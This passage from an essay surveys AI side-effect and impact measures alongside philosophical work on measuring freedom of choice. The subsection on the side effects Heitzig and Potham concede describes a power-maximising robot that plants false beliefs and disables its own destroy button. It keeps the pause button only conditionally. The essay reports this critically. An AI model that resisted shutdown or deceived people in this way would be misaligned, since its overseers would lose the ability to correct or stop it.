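The next tests used SafeLife, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop in complex ways. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that no cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by approaching it. Unlike the earlier grids, which were a handful of fixed layouts with one immediate side effect each, SafeLife generates its levels at random, offers many opportunities for side effects, and lets a disturbance spread over time.

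*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the SafeLife benchmark, cautioned that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before they could be applied to large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest overhead. A conference reviewer of the paper noted that the method earned at least as much task reward as PPO, a standard learning algorithm, while causing significantly fewer side effects.

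This is better evidence than the small grids provided that the method can work in a world too large to enumerate. It is also more surprising, because one random goal seems a weak basis for protecting anything. But the agent could cause fewer side effects overall and still cause the worst ones, and a single random goal gives no reason to expect it to spare what people would miss most.

### Paying for a replacement

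Counting attainable goals might give a sensible penalty for breaking an egg without anyone telling the robot what eggs are worth. For most goals that involve an egg, breaking one only adds the time it takes to get another. If the discount factor is 0.99 and a trip to the shop takes 20 steps, breaking the egg lowers the attainable score for serving an omelette by 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a factory machine takes 500 steps to rebuild, breaking it lowers the attainable score for making widgets by more than 99%. The world model can supply these replacement times because they are facts about how the world works. Breaking a versatile machine also affects more goals than breaking an egg does.

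In relative reachability, a designer has to specify that a kitchen with a new egg is close to a kitchen with the old one. When a measure counts attainable goals, the goals contain that information. Either egg satisfies the goal of serving an omelette, but only the old egg satisfies the goal of keeping that particular egg.

By the same reasoning, breaking an heirloom vase counts as a small loss. Suppose a shop sells vases and the trip again takes 20 steps. If any vase would serve equally well for 99 out of 100 goals involving the heirloom, and one goal requires the original, breaking it causes an average loss of (99 × 0.18 + 1)/100, or about 0.19, which is hardly more than for the egg. The difficulty of replacing an object is a good guide to its value when people want it for its use, but it leaves out attachment to a particular object, which is why the heirloom mattered.

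Turner distinguishes effects that matter for almost any goal from effects that matter only for some. Painting cars pink leaves most other goals attainable, but filling the universe with pink cars leaves hardly any. A fire that destroys a factory, or an AI system that takes control of most resources, would likewise hinder people with very different aims. Turner mainly hopes the method will prevent such losses, so that people can still correct the system afterwards. A robot could break an heirloom without defeating that purpose. Stuart Armstrong objects that a robot must sometimes cause a loss that would be terrible for some possible goal, and that only human preferences determine when it may.

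### What random goals bring with them

Random goals don't mention eggs or vases, but they do assign scores to states, so the state description still affects the result. A simplified case makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the robot can stay in any state it reaches, and the discount factor is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters. The best it can do per step on a random goal is then the highest score among the states it can reach. The average maximum of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1). An action that reduces the number of reachable states from n to m therefore costs, on average,

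n/(n + 1) − m/(m + 1)

In the 20-state model, where the intact egg can be in nine positions, breaking the egg leaves 2 states reachable and breaking the vase leaves 10. The penalty is 20/21 − 2/3 ≈ 0.29 for the egg and 20/21 − 10/11 ≈ 0.04 for the vase, compared with 0.9 and 0.5 under relative reachability. Random goals therefore strengthen the hidden weighting, with the egg now counting more than six times as much as the vase instead of just under twice as much.

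The goal set also determines how losses add up. A room with 20 items, each either whole or permanently broken, has about a million possible states. The table gives the average loss from the first breakage and from the last, under the same simplifying assumptions.

| Goal set | First item broken | Twentieth item broken |
|---|---|---|
| One goal per state | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Random score for every state | 0.000001 | 0.17 |
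| Two goals per item (whole, broken) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If every state gets a random score, the first breakage reduces the attainable states from a million to half a million but barely lowers the best attainable score. Random scoring takes the replacement argument too far, because it treats an arbitrary state without the heirloom as a substitute for a state with it.

The calculation is a reason not to assume that five random goals would be enough in a house, as they were in the gridworlds. It doesn't contradict the gridworld results, which came from much smaller worlds where travel time did matter.

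Using two goals for each item avoids both extremes. In a kitchen with 20 such items, any β between 8 and 80 would let the robot make the five-egg omelette and still walk around the vase. But someone has to decide what counts as an item, and the penalty for losing an egg is the same as for losing the heirloom.

For more complex worlds, Turner and colleagues suggest a small set of auxiliary goals with some relevance to the task. A robot could first learn to handle vases, clean, and make widgets. When it later received a more ambitious job, it would be penalized for changing its ability to do any of these things. The designer would need to know that vases are worth including, but would not have to list the ways of damaging one. This takes some information about values, but much less than assigning a value to each item.

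The future-tasks method explicitly weights goals equally, using a uniform distribution over goal states. In tests, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the reward from a sample of ten tasks drawn from this distribution. On a puzzle where a robot collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way, a robot rewarded for being able to return to the start got both boxes stuck, while one given an exact version of the future-tasks reward got neither stuck. A neural-network approximation averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes and 1.04 with three. These tests support keeping later tasks possible, but the boxes were all equally important, so a uniform distribution could not have ranked them wrongly. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of distribution open and mention that a system could learn it from human feedback.

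### Counting what people can achieve

All these methods measure what the robot can achieve, which may differ from what its owner can achieve. A robot that locks its owner out of the kitchen can still use everything inside. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead measures the options of the people around the robot. This measure is also the robot's whole objective, with no separate task reward, and the robot is not given people's goals and does not infer them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms.

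In the revised version, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. The goal of having an egg in the kitchen, for example, is the set of all states with an egg in the kitchen. Every state must belong to at least one goal. For each goal g, the robot calculates a capability C_g(s), which is 1 if the current state s belongs to g. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the average capability at the next step, assuming the person acts as someone with that goal would. Capability is therefore a discounted probability of success. It depends on a model of human behaviour, which can include mistakes, habits and social norms.

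The person's power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ over all goals g of C_g(s)^ζ

Someone who can bring about any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Each goal's probability is raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, lets the person reach any of the four goals with probability 1/2, which gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

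Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom requires that power depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. Three further axioms require that power rise continuously with each capability, that a goal with the same capability in two states not affect which state ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal change nothing. Together, the four axioms make power an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. A preference for reliability makes each term a convex function of capability. Requiring that an equal delay to all goals leave the ranking of states unchanged makes each term capability raised to a fixed exponent. The last axiom requires power to add up across parts of the world that don't interact, which makes power a logarithm of the sum.

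The derivation makes clear what a neutral measure assumes, but it takes Neutrality as a premise. Heitzig and Potham ignore actual goals because these change and are hard to identify, which makes any prediction of them uncertain. That is a good reason to consider many possible goals, but it doesn't imply that all of them should count equally.

The formula gives much the same result for the egg and the heirloom as the earlier logarithmic measure did. If each item gives its owner an independent choice between keeping it whole and breaking it, and nobody can mend or replace it, breaking either one is a loss of 1 bit.

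The size of the loss does depend on how many other options the person has. Losing one of two certain goals removes 1 bit, while losing one of a thousand removes about 0.0014 bits. The same broken vase therefore counts for more if its owner has few other options.

#### More options can mean less power

People make more mistakes when they have more options, so a longer menu can reduce power. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses among k actions, each leading to a different goal, with a rationality parameter β_h. (This is unrelated to the penalty weight β.) The probability of choosing the intended action is e^β_h / (e^β_h + k − 1). Power is then highest at

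k = (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β_h = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options and is worth 1.09 bits. A menu of 20 options is worth only 0.65 bits, about as much as a menu of two.

This is sensible advice for designing a menu, but it is awkward for a rule about lost options, because a robot that permanently removes 14 of the 20 options has increased the person's measured power. Under the Neutrality axiom, it doesn't matter which 14 are removed, so they may include the one option the person cares about. Measures that count each lost state or goal separately would at least register the removal as a loss.

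Irreversible actions can also make the robot ask for confirmation, since the person can change their mind until the robot acts. In one example, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. The robot's best policy is to ask for confirmation once and then obey, because the person could never attain the goal if the robot never obeyed.

#### Some people count for more

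Neutrality applies to goals, but the way Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people is deliberately unequal. Present power across the population is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ over all people of 2^(−ξ × I(s))

where ξ determines how strongly the measure favours those with the least power. At ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 is a loss that no increase in the power of one other person who also had 1 bit can make up for. The full objective has six parameters that Heitzig and Potham call normative, which also cover how present power trades off against future power and how to treat uncertainty. A designer can therefore avoid ranking goals and still have to make several value judgements.

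#### A test with a locked door

The 2025 paper includes a small experiment with a robot and a person in a grid world. A locked door that the person cannot open blocks the person's way to a green square. The robot doesn't know that the person wants to reach the square, and its set of possible human goals contains every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

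The robot helped without knowing the person's goal, which a penalty on side effects alone would not have achieved. But the goal set suited the task well, because the person wanted to be in a particular cell and the possible goals were cells. Opening the door made more cells attainable, and the robot didn't have to destroy one option to create another. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the measure would handle an egg and an heirloom. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

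#### The side effects that Heitzig and Potham concede

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to do some things that people may not want. It might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them less able to achieve their goals. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. And it might resist being switched off.

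In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused. A pause button gives the person one extra bit, but each pause removes ten. If the person might also destroy the robot, the robot disables the destroy button, because that loss would be permanent. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such effects undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence works only if the measure counts the right things, and it leaves out reasons such as an owner's wish to save an heirloom by stopping the robot.

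#### Where the goals come from

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. In a 2026 appendix, they consider making each state a goal, so that the designer wouldn't have to choose a separate list. But the weighting would then depend on the state description again. They had rejected single-state goals in 2025 as too specific for complex worlds and badly behaved when someone refines the world model. For example, breaking the egg counts for more once the model records the egg's position.

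Heitzig and Potham would rather derive the goal set from language models, which encode what people generally want. Such a set could leave out the positions of dust and eggs, because hardly anyone has goals about them. The formula would still count every goal equally, but the goal set would now contain information about human values. They also suggest that the robot could replace the equal sum with an average over goals whose probabilities it learns. They see an advantage in needing only statistics about people in general, not data about any individual's goals. However, such statistics could miss an owner's attachment to one particular vase.

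## Counting options in the theory of freedom

Economists and philosophers have had much the same dispute about freedom of choice. They ask when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another, and whether the answer depends on what the options are worth. In economics, an opportunity set, or menu, is the set of things a person could choose. A principle much like Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom was central to this dispute by 1990.

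### Three axioms that force a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank finite menus by the freedom they offer. Write A ≿ B if menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ∼ B if they offer the same amount, and A ≻ B if A offers strictly more. The ranking has to be transitive, so if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. It also has to satisfy three axioms:

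- No choice: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. For any options x and y, {x} ∼ {y}.
- Some choice: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. For any two different options x and y, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}.

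Only one ranking satisfies all three. It says that A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

To see why, we can start with {a} ∼ {b} and add the same new options to both menus, one at a time. By Independence, they still tie after each addition, so exchanging one option for another never changes the amount of freedom. A series of such exchanges can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size tie. Similarly, if we start with {a, b} ≻ {a} and add the same new options to both, the larger menu still ranks higher, so adding an option to any menu increases freedom. If A has more options than B, then some part of A is the same size as B and ties with it, and A offers more freedom than that part, so A ≻ B.

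Pattanaik and Xu described the axioms as plausible but called the principle that follows from them "naive". One of their own examples, recounted in Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, shows why: a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car, although each menu has two options. Anyone who shares this judgment must give up at least one axiom.

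Different examples make different axioms look wrong. The table applies each axiom to two cars that differ only in colour, and to the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of walking home with hopping home on one leg.

| Axiom | Near-identical options | Worthless options |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | {blue car} ∼ {red car} is reasonable | {walk} ∼ {hop} is implausible |
| Some choice | {blue car, red car} ≻ {blue car} is true by a tiny margin at most | {walk, hop} ≻ {walk} is implausible |
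| Independence | {red car} ∼ {train} implies {blue car, red car} ∼ {blue car, train}, which is implausible | {walk} ≻ {hop} implies {walk, lift} ≻ {hop, lift}, which is doubtful if everyone would take the lift |

Near-identical options are mainly a problem for Independence, because how much freedom a blue car adds depends on whether the person already has a red one. The other two axioms apply regardless of what an option is like, so worthless options are mainly a problem for them.

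Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested how much each axiom contributes by weakening them in turn. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, the axioms permit just one other ranking, in which all menus tie. If adding the same option to two menus may also turn a strict ranking into a tie, but not reverse it, then freedom can stop increasing beyond a certain number of options, so that four options might offer as much freedom as forty. Every ranking that the weakened axioms permit still depends only on the number of options. Foster concludes that this is mainly due to the No choice axiom, and reads the theorem as describing what someone can say about freedom when they know only how many options there are. He also suggests a weighted count, which would add up a separate value for each option.

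### Letting preferences in

Sen argued that people cannot judge how much effective freedom a menu offers without considering preferences. A person allowed only to walk home is better placed than one allowed only to hop home, because almost anyone would rather walk.

The simplest way to use preferences is to rank menus by their best option, as economists usually do. This handles hopping correctly but makes every other option worthless. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. If she is certain of that, then by this ranking a menu with only civil engineering is as good as one with every occupation, and a society that closed all the others to her would have taken nothing away. Sen's 1991 proposal takes more of the menu into account. Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if each option in B can be paired with a different option in A that is at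 least as good. But this rule cannot compare some menus. With five options in a strict order of preference, Foster says it leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided.

#### What a reasonable person might want

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed considering all the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant if at least one such person would prefer it to every other available option. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should make no difference.

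Jones and Sugden proved that this idea conflicts with the No choice axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Walking is then a significant addition to a menu with only hopping, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, but hopping is an insignificant addition to a menu with only walking, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. It follows that {walk} ≻ {hop}, whereas under the No choice axiom the two tie. Anyone who wants to ignore worthless additions must therefore accept that some single options offer more freedom than others.

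Foster turns the same idea into a number: the number of options a menu "covers". A menu covers an option if, under every reasonable preference, it contains something at least as good. Suppose a person might walk, cycle or hop home. The table compares a plain count with the number of options covered in two cases. In the first, the only reasonable preference is to walk first, cycle second and hop last. In the second, it is also reasonable to put cycling ahead of walking.

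| Menu | Plain count | One preference | Two preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| hop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| walk | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| walk, hop | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| walk, cycle | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If the reasonable set contains only one preference order, the measure ranks menus by their best option. With two orders, adding cycling to a menu that has walking raises the measure, but adding hopping still does not. If every possible order counted as reasonable, a menu would cover only its own options, and the measure would be the plain count. Using a plain count in this framework therefore means accepting that a reasonable person might rank hopping first, cycling second and walking last.

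The method can compare some menus even when the preferences conflict. In another of Foster's examples, a film fan sometimes wants as much dancing and as little fighting as possible, and sometimes the reverse, so the two moods rank four films in opposite orders. A menu of the first and last films in either ranking offers more freedom than a menu of the middle two, because it has a better choice for each mood. But someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Jones and Sugden took the set as given.

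#### Counting only essential options

Clemens Puppe suggested starting from the options themselves, calling an option essential to a menu if removing it reduces the person's freedom. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu use axioms based on this notion to derive a rule for comparing two menus. The rule ranks first whichever menu has more of the options that are essential to the two menus combined. If every option is always essential, the rule simply counts options. If each menu has exactly one essential option, the rule ranks menus by their best option.

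The definition doesn't determine which options are essential, because it refers to the ranking it is meant to help construct. One answer is to call an option essential if it is the best on the menu under some reasonable preference, but that again raises the question of whose preferences are reasonable.

The rule can also rank sets of options in a cycle. An example from Puppe and Xu has six options, which could be three old bicycles, a good bicycle, a train and a boat. Each old bicycle is essential if the good one is unavailable, but not if it is available. The three old bicycles then offer more freedom than the train and the boat, by three essential options to two. The train and the boat offer more than the good bicycle, by two to one. But the good bicycle offers more than the three old ones, by one to zero. Puppe and Xu show that the rule avoids such cycles only under very restrictive conditions,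 and conclude that a freedom ranking probably needs more information.

They also acknowledge that the rule ignores how similar the options are. If some reasonable person would prefer the red car and another the blue one, both are essential, and the two cars together count for as much as a car and a train.

### Variety instead of number

Diversity measures address that problem. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed ranking menus by the range of their options instead of the number, and also studied ways to combine the two. Garnett gives several examples in which range, rather than number, seems to matter. A person choosing between a fridge with 50 identical cans of Coke and one with 500 has hardly any reason to prefer the second. A state that allows only heterosexual marriage does not make up for this by offering the marriage licence in many fonts.

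A diversity measure depends on a judgement of how similar any two options are, and that judgement can be as disputed as a judgement of value. Two religious services that differ in a few words might seem interchangeable to an outsider but very different to the congregation. Garnett mentions collectors, for whom a new item can be more valuable because it closely resembles those they already have. Measuring variety also doesn't exclude worthless options. Hopping is very unlike walking, so a measure of variety alone would rate the ability to hop home above a second pair of walking shoes.

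### Freedom beyond the value of particular options

The philosopher Ian Carter defends a neutral measure. He distinguishes the specific value of a freedom, which comes from being able to do a particular thing, from its non-specific value, which comes from having freedom at all. In an interview with Costella (2021), *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter said that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard, rather than defining it by something they can already measure, such as utility, and that they say people should have more of it, or equal amounts. He thinks such claims need an account of what it means to have more freedom. He measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person is able to make.

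Garnett lists reasons for valuing options that don't depend on any particular option being valuable. A state's judgements of value may be wrong, and people can be confident in their own values only if others are able to challenge them. Experiments in living lead to discoveries that benefit everyone. Acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life, and it is unfair to coerce people for reasons they can reasonably reject.

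The best-known challenge to counting options comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who compared traffic lights with religious liberty in 1979. Communist Albania had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Britain allowed religion, though many Britons never went to church, and its traffic lights stopped drivers many times a day. If freedom depended only on how many acts a country prevents, Albania might have been the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that people compare freedoms by how much the restricted activities matter.

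A defender of counting could reply that we should count plans instead of single acts. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves almost every plan for the day possible, whereas a ban on worship rules out every plan that includes it. Counting plans might well give the right answer for Albania, but that answer would depend on the choice to count plans and on how finely to divide them. Garnett discusses Sugden's argument that nobody can divide liberties into countable units without adopting some view of what matters. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to record nine positions for an egg. Garnett thinks the reasons for valuing liberty can guide the division, which would make a count possible, but the count would still depend on values.

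Garnett concludes that a measure of liberty should include a pure count but also give extra weight to especially valuable liberties. How much extra weight depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, and he thinks argument can make progress on that question. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who accepts that people misjudge the value of particular freedoms but points out that they very often judge it correctly. The possibility of error is therefore a reason not to rely wholly on such judgements, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

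The argument from error also seems to support a measure other than a count of options. Someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, but who might be mistaken, wants insurance. As Garnett observes, a train provides better insurance than a red car, because whatever turns out to be wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too. How well an option insures against error therefore depends on which mistakes are likely.

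### Flexibility and future tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled this kind of insurance as a person choosing a menu now and an item from it later. Such a person prefers flexibility if a menu is always at least as good to them as any part of it, and two menus combined can be better than either alone. The second condition makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want, but not for someone who ranks menus by their best option, since the best item in the combined menu must already be in one of the two.

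Kreps proved that one more condition is enough to treat the person as uncertain about their own future tastes. If an option adds nothing to a menu, it must also add nothing to any larger menu that includes the first one. The value of a menu A is then

V(A) = Σ over possible tastes s of p(s) × (max over x in A of u(x, s))

where p(s) is the probability of taste s, and u(x, s) is how good option x would be under that taste. The economist Kenneth Arrow later used this form, with explicit probabilities, to measure freedom. Kreps's version combines p and u into a single number, because choices between menus cannot reveal them separately. A person may value an option because they are quite likely to want it a little or because there is a small chance that they will want it a lot.

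The model handles both awkward examples. Suppose there is a 45% chance that a person will want a car of any colour, a 5% chance that only a red car will do, and a 50% chance that only a train will do. An option is worth 1 if it meets the person's wish and 0 if it doesn't. A blue car alone is worth 0.45. Adding a red car raises the value to 0.50, and adding a train instead raises it to 0.95. The red car adds little because it mostly satisfies wishes that the blue car already satisfies, so the model needs no separate measure of similarity. Hopping adds nothing because there is no chance that the person will want to hop.

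#### The tastes that make counting correct

A plain count is a special case of this formula. Suppose there are n options, the person will eventually want exactly one of them and get nothing from the rest, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each option on the menu then adds 1/n, so

V(A) = |A|/n

Under this assumption, a blue car is useless to someone who turns out to want a red one, and a person is as likely to want to hop home as to walk. Krakovna and colleagues made the same assumption about a robot's later tasks when they gave every state an equal chance of being the goal.

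No other kind of taste makes the value of a menu exactly proportional to its size, provided that an empty menu is worth 0 and no option has negative value. If two options were both worth something under the same taste, a menu with both would be worth less than the sum of their values, because the person uses only the better one. Exact counting therefore requires that no option be a substitute for another. If the options are not equally likely to be the only one the person wants, the formula gives a count that weights each option by that probability.

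It takes less to reproduce only the ranking. Foster shows that V ranks menus by size if every possible order of preference is equally likely and the value of an option is the number of options that it equals or beats, though he regards these assumptions as unrealistic. But V does not fall by the same amount with each lost option. With k of n options available, the expected value of the best is k(n + 1)/(k + 1). For n = 20, going from two options to one lowers this value from 14 to 10.5, while going from 20 to 19 lowers it only from 20 to 19.95. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem determines only the order of menus, so even someone who accepts all three axioms still has to decide how much a lost option matters.

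### How people judge menus

In Kreps's model, an extra option is valuable only if the person might use it. Carter and others think the freedom to choose an option can be valuable even if there is no chance the person will use it. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people agree, in a survey of 4,902 participants in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States.

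Participants read about two men who needed the same low-risk operation and four days of recovery in hospital. The men had different insurance plans, which determined the hospitals they could choose from. Each hospital had separate percentage ratings for its staff and comfort, and the researchers told participants that the medical care was equally good everywhere. In each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better, all things considered.

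Five of the comparisons added a third hospital to a plan with two good ones, each rated about 70% for staff and 90% for comfort. The table gives the percentage of participants who favoured the larger plan.

| Added hospital (staff, comfort) | More freedom | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical to the others (70%, 90%) | 73% | 52% |
| Better staff, less comfort (80%, 75%) | 75% | 60% |
| Slightly worse in both (68%, 88%) | 67% | 41% |
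| Clearly worse in both (60%, 60%) | 64% | 36% |
| Very bad in both (20%, 30%) | 55% | 25% |

The added hospital's similarity to the others hardly affected participants' judgements of freedom, and most participants thought that even a very bad hospital added freedom. Their judgements of the plans depended much more on quality. In the last comparison, 28% preferred the plan without the very bad hospital, slightly more than preferred the plan with it.

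The survey also tested the No choice axiom by describing two men who each had only one hospital. One man's hospital was rated 80% on both scales, and the other's was rated 60%. Of the participants, 55% said that the men had equal freedom, while 42% took quality into account and said that the man with the better hospital had more.

Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant's answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules. For freedom, 68% of participants fitted a rule based mainly on the number of options, and 38% fitted the plain count. For the overall value of a plan, only 16% fitted a rule based mainly on number, while 37% fitted one based on the best option. The results were very similar across countries.

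To test whether people value freedom for its own sake, the researchers looked at cases in which a participant thought that one plan offered more freedom but that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Participants preferred the plan with more freedom in 48% of these cases, and 85% of those who faced at least one such case did so at least once. They preferred it in 56% of cases where they thought the best hospitals were equally good, but in only 27% of cases where they thought its best hospital was worse.

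Uncertain tastes cannot explain all of this. A hospital that is worse than another in both respects would be the wrong choice whatever someone's taste, but participants still favoured the plan with more freedom in 40% of the relevant cases that flexibility could not explain. They may have had other practical reasons, since a third hospital might be closer to home or have a bed when the others are full. Ferreira and colleagues think distance is very unlikely to explain why people would want access to a hospital rated 20% and 30%. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by favouring the larger plan. The survey is good evidence that many people see some value in options they would never use, but weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice to keep them.

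## Arguments that a neutral measure cannot be both safe and useful

A robot that acts cannot keep every option open, even though people may see some value in keeping a hospital that nobody would choose. Yudkowsky (2015) described the resulting difficulty in *Safe impact measure*, before researchers proposed relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. A safe measure has to detect every change to anything a person might care about, so that no action can destroy a lot of value and still score as low impact. It must also raise few enough false alarms that some useful plans score as low impact.

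Yudkowsky hoped to meet both requirements without describing human values. An action's effect on the things people care about is only part of its total effect, so a simple measure of the total might give an upper bound on the part that matters to people. He also found it easy to imagine aliens with quite different minds working on the same problem and finding a measure that people would consider safe. Similarly, the wiki page *low impact* suggests that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a machine could learn with a manageable amount of training.

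The obvious upper bounds are too loose to use. Counting the particles an action affects rules out every action, as the twitching thumb example showed. Adding up how far each atom ends up from where it would otherwise have been is no better, because the weather amplifies small disturbances, so even a sneeze would get an enormous score.

In 2018 and 2019, the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah argued that any measure that is both safe and useful must contain some information about what people care about. This conclusion is more general than the failure of two crude bounds, which doesn't rule out a better one.

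### The bucket of water

In an example Armstrong published in 2019, a robot's quickest route to its destination is through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the robot would kick it into the pool on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water.

Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people want back. In Armstrong's example, the bucket might hold ordinary water, in which case people care only about the quantity and the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, restoring that exact balance takes a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's beloved husband took before he died, that person may care about the very molecules, and then the loss is permanent.

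The argument has four premises:

1. The pool, the bucket and the water can be physically the same in all three situations.
2. A neutral measure uses only physical facts of this kind, so it gives the kick the same score each time.
3. The right action is not the same each time.
4. Always leaving the bucket alone is no solution, because a robot that followed that policy consistently would never do anything.

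The first three premises imply that a neutral measure leads to the wrong action in at least one situation. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how bad the mistake is. Suppose the owner's loss is 0 for the ordinary water, 5 for the industrial water and 50 for the bath water. The table compares a case where kicking the bucket only saves time worth 0.2 with a case where the bucket blocks the only way to a job worth 10.

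| Water | Owner's loss | Best action if there is a way round | Best action if the bucket blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | kick | kick |
| Balanced for industry | 5 | go round | kick |
| Last bath | 50 | go round | give up the job |

If there is a way round, a robot that always takes it loses only 0.2 for each ordinary bucket and never spills the bath water. If there is no way round, a penalty below 10 makes the robot kick every bucket, with a net loss of 40 when the bucket holds the bath water. A penalty above 10 makes the robot give up every job, including those where nobody wanted the water. The example is therefore a much stronger objection to neutral measures when caution means giving up a lot of reward. Armstrong added the fourth premise for this reason, after readers replied that the robot could avoid the bucket.

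The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the rest of the world differs between the three situations even though the water may be the same. One commenter imagined that the industrial water was going to a nuclear reactor that would explode if the salts were wrong. A good world model would predict the explosion, so a measure could treat that bucket differently without any information about preferences. Another commenter made the replacement argument from attainable utility preservation, by which a useful mixture that is hard to remake would count for more than one that is useless or easy to remake.

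The widow's attachment is also a physical fact, since it depends on her memories and affects what she will do if she finds the bucket empty. A complete model of the world would therefore include it. But nothing in a neutral measure would give her grief more weight than any other change of similar size, such as a change in where she decides to sit. So the world model may already contain the information needed to tell the buckets apart, but a neutral measure can't use it to determine what matters.

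### Physical significance

If some differences between states are physically more significant than others, a measure could ignore the insignificant ones without consulting anyone's preferences. A commenter on the bucket example sketched a way to do this based on how well a description of the world now predicts the world later.

The commenter called quantities that help with prediction good descriptive measures. In a box of sand that someone is shaking, for example, knowing the average speed of the grains narrows the near future to a compact range of possibilities. A scrambled code computed from the position of a single atom also contains information, but almost none of it helps with prediction. In a simplified solar system, total energy remains informative forever and the positions of the largest bodies remain informative for a long time, but the velocities of a few random specks of dust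 soon provide very little information.

The robot then gets an hour to act and a further hour in which it could reverse what it did. An action counts as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good descriptive measures close to what they would have been had it done nothing, whether or not it actually does so. On this definition, the robot is allowed to tip out a bucket of ordinary water, because mixing it into the pool changes nothing useful for prediction. It is not allowed to tip out the reactor's water, because radiation levels and the operation of power stations help to predict a great deal.

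Armstrong replied that this is close to the physical concept of entropy, which groups detailed arrangements of matter into larger classes, called macrostates, and ignores differences within a class. But people draw the classes differently on different occasions, so no single physical grouping can match them all. Purple-tinted alcohol is an acceptable replacement for the water if someone needs any liquid at all, but nothing is acceptable if the bucket holds the husband's bath water.

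The commenter answered that the definition referred only to future consequences, and offered a simpler rule that the robot should not knowably affect large amounts of energy. The rule would let a robot shuffle an already well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the order turned out to have a huge effect, because the robot couldn't know what that effect would be. It would forbid launching nuclear weapons or releasing machines that copy themselves across the Earth.

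These examples suggest that a physical rule could prevent some very large disasters. It is much less reliable for smaller losses, because energy is a poor guide to how much people care about a loss. Burning a five-gram sheet of paper releases roughly 80 kilojoules, while bringing a litre of water to the boil takes about 335. The rule would therefore treat boiling the water as about four times as significant as burning the only copy of a will, and a limit low enough to protect the will would also prevent the robot from boiling a kettle. Counting the will's later consequences, when the heirs divide the estate, would require the rule to follow those consequences through a society, and the total energy involved may be the same whichever heir gets the house. The commenter presented the scheme as a rough sketch with missing details and would not have been surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

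### The yellow light

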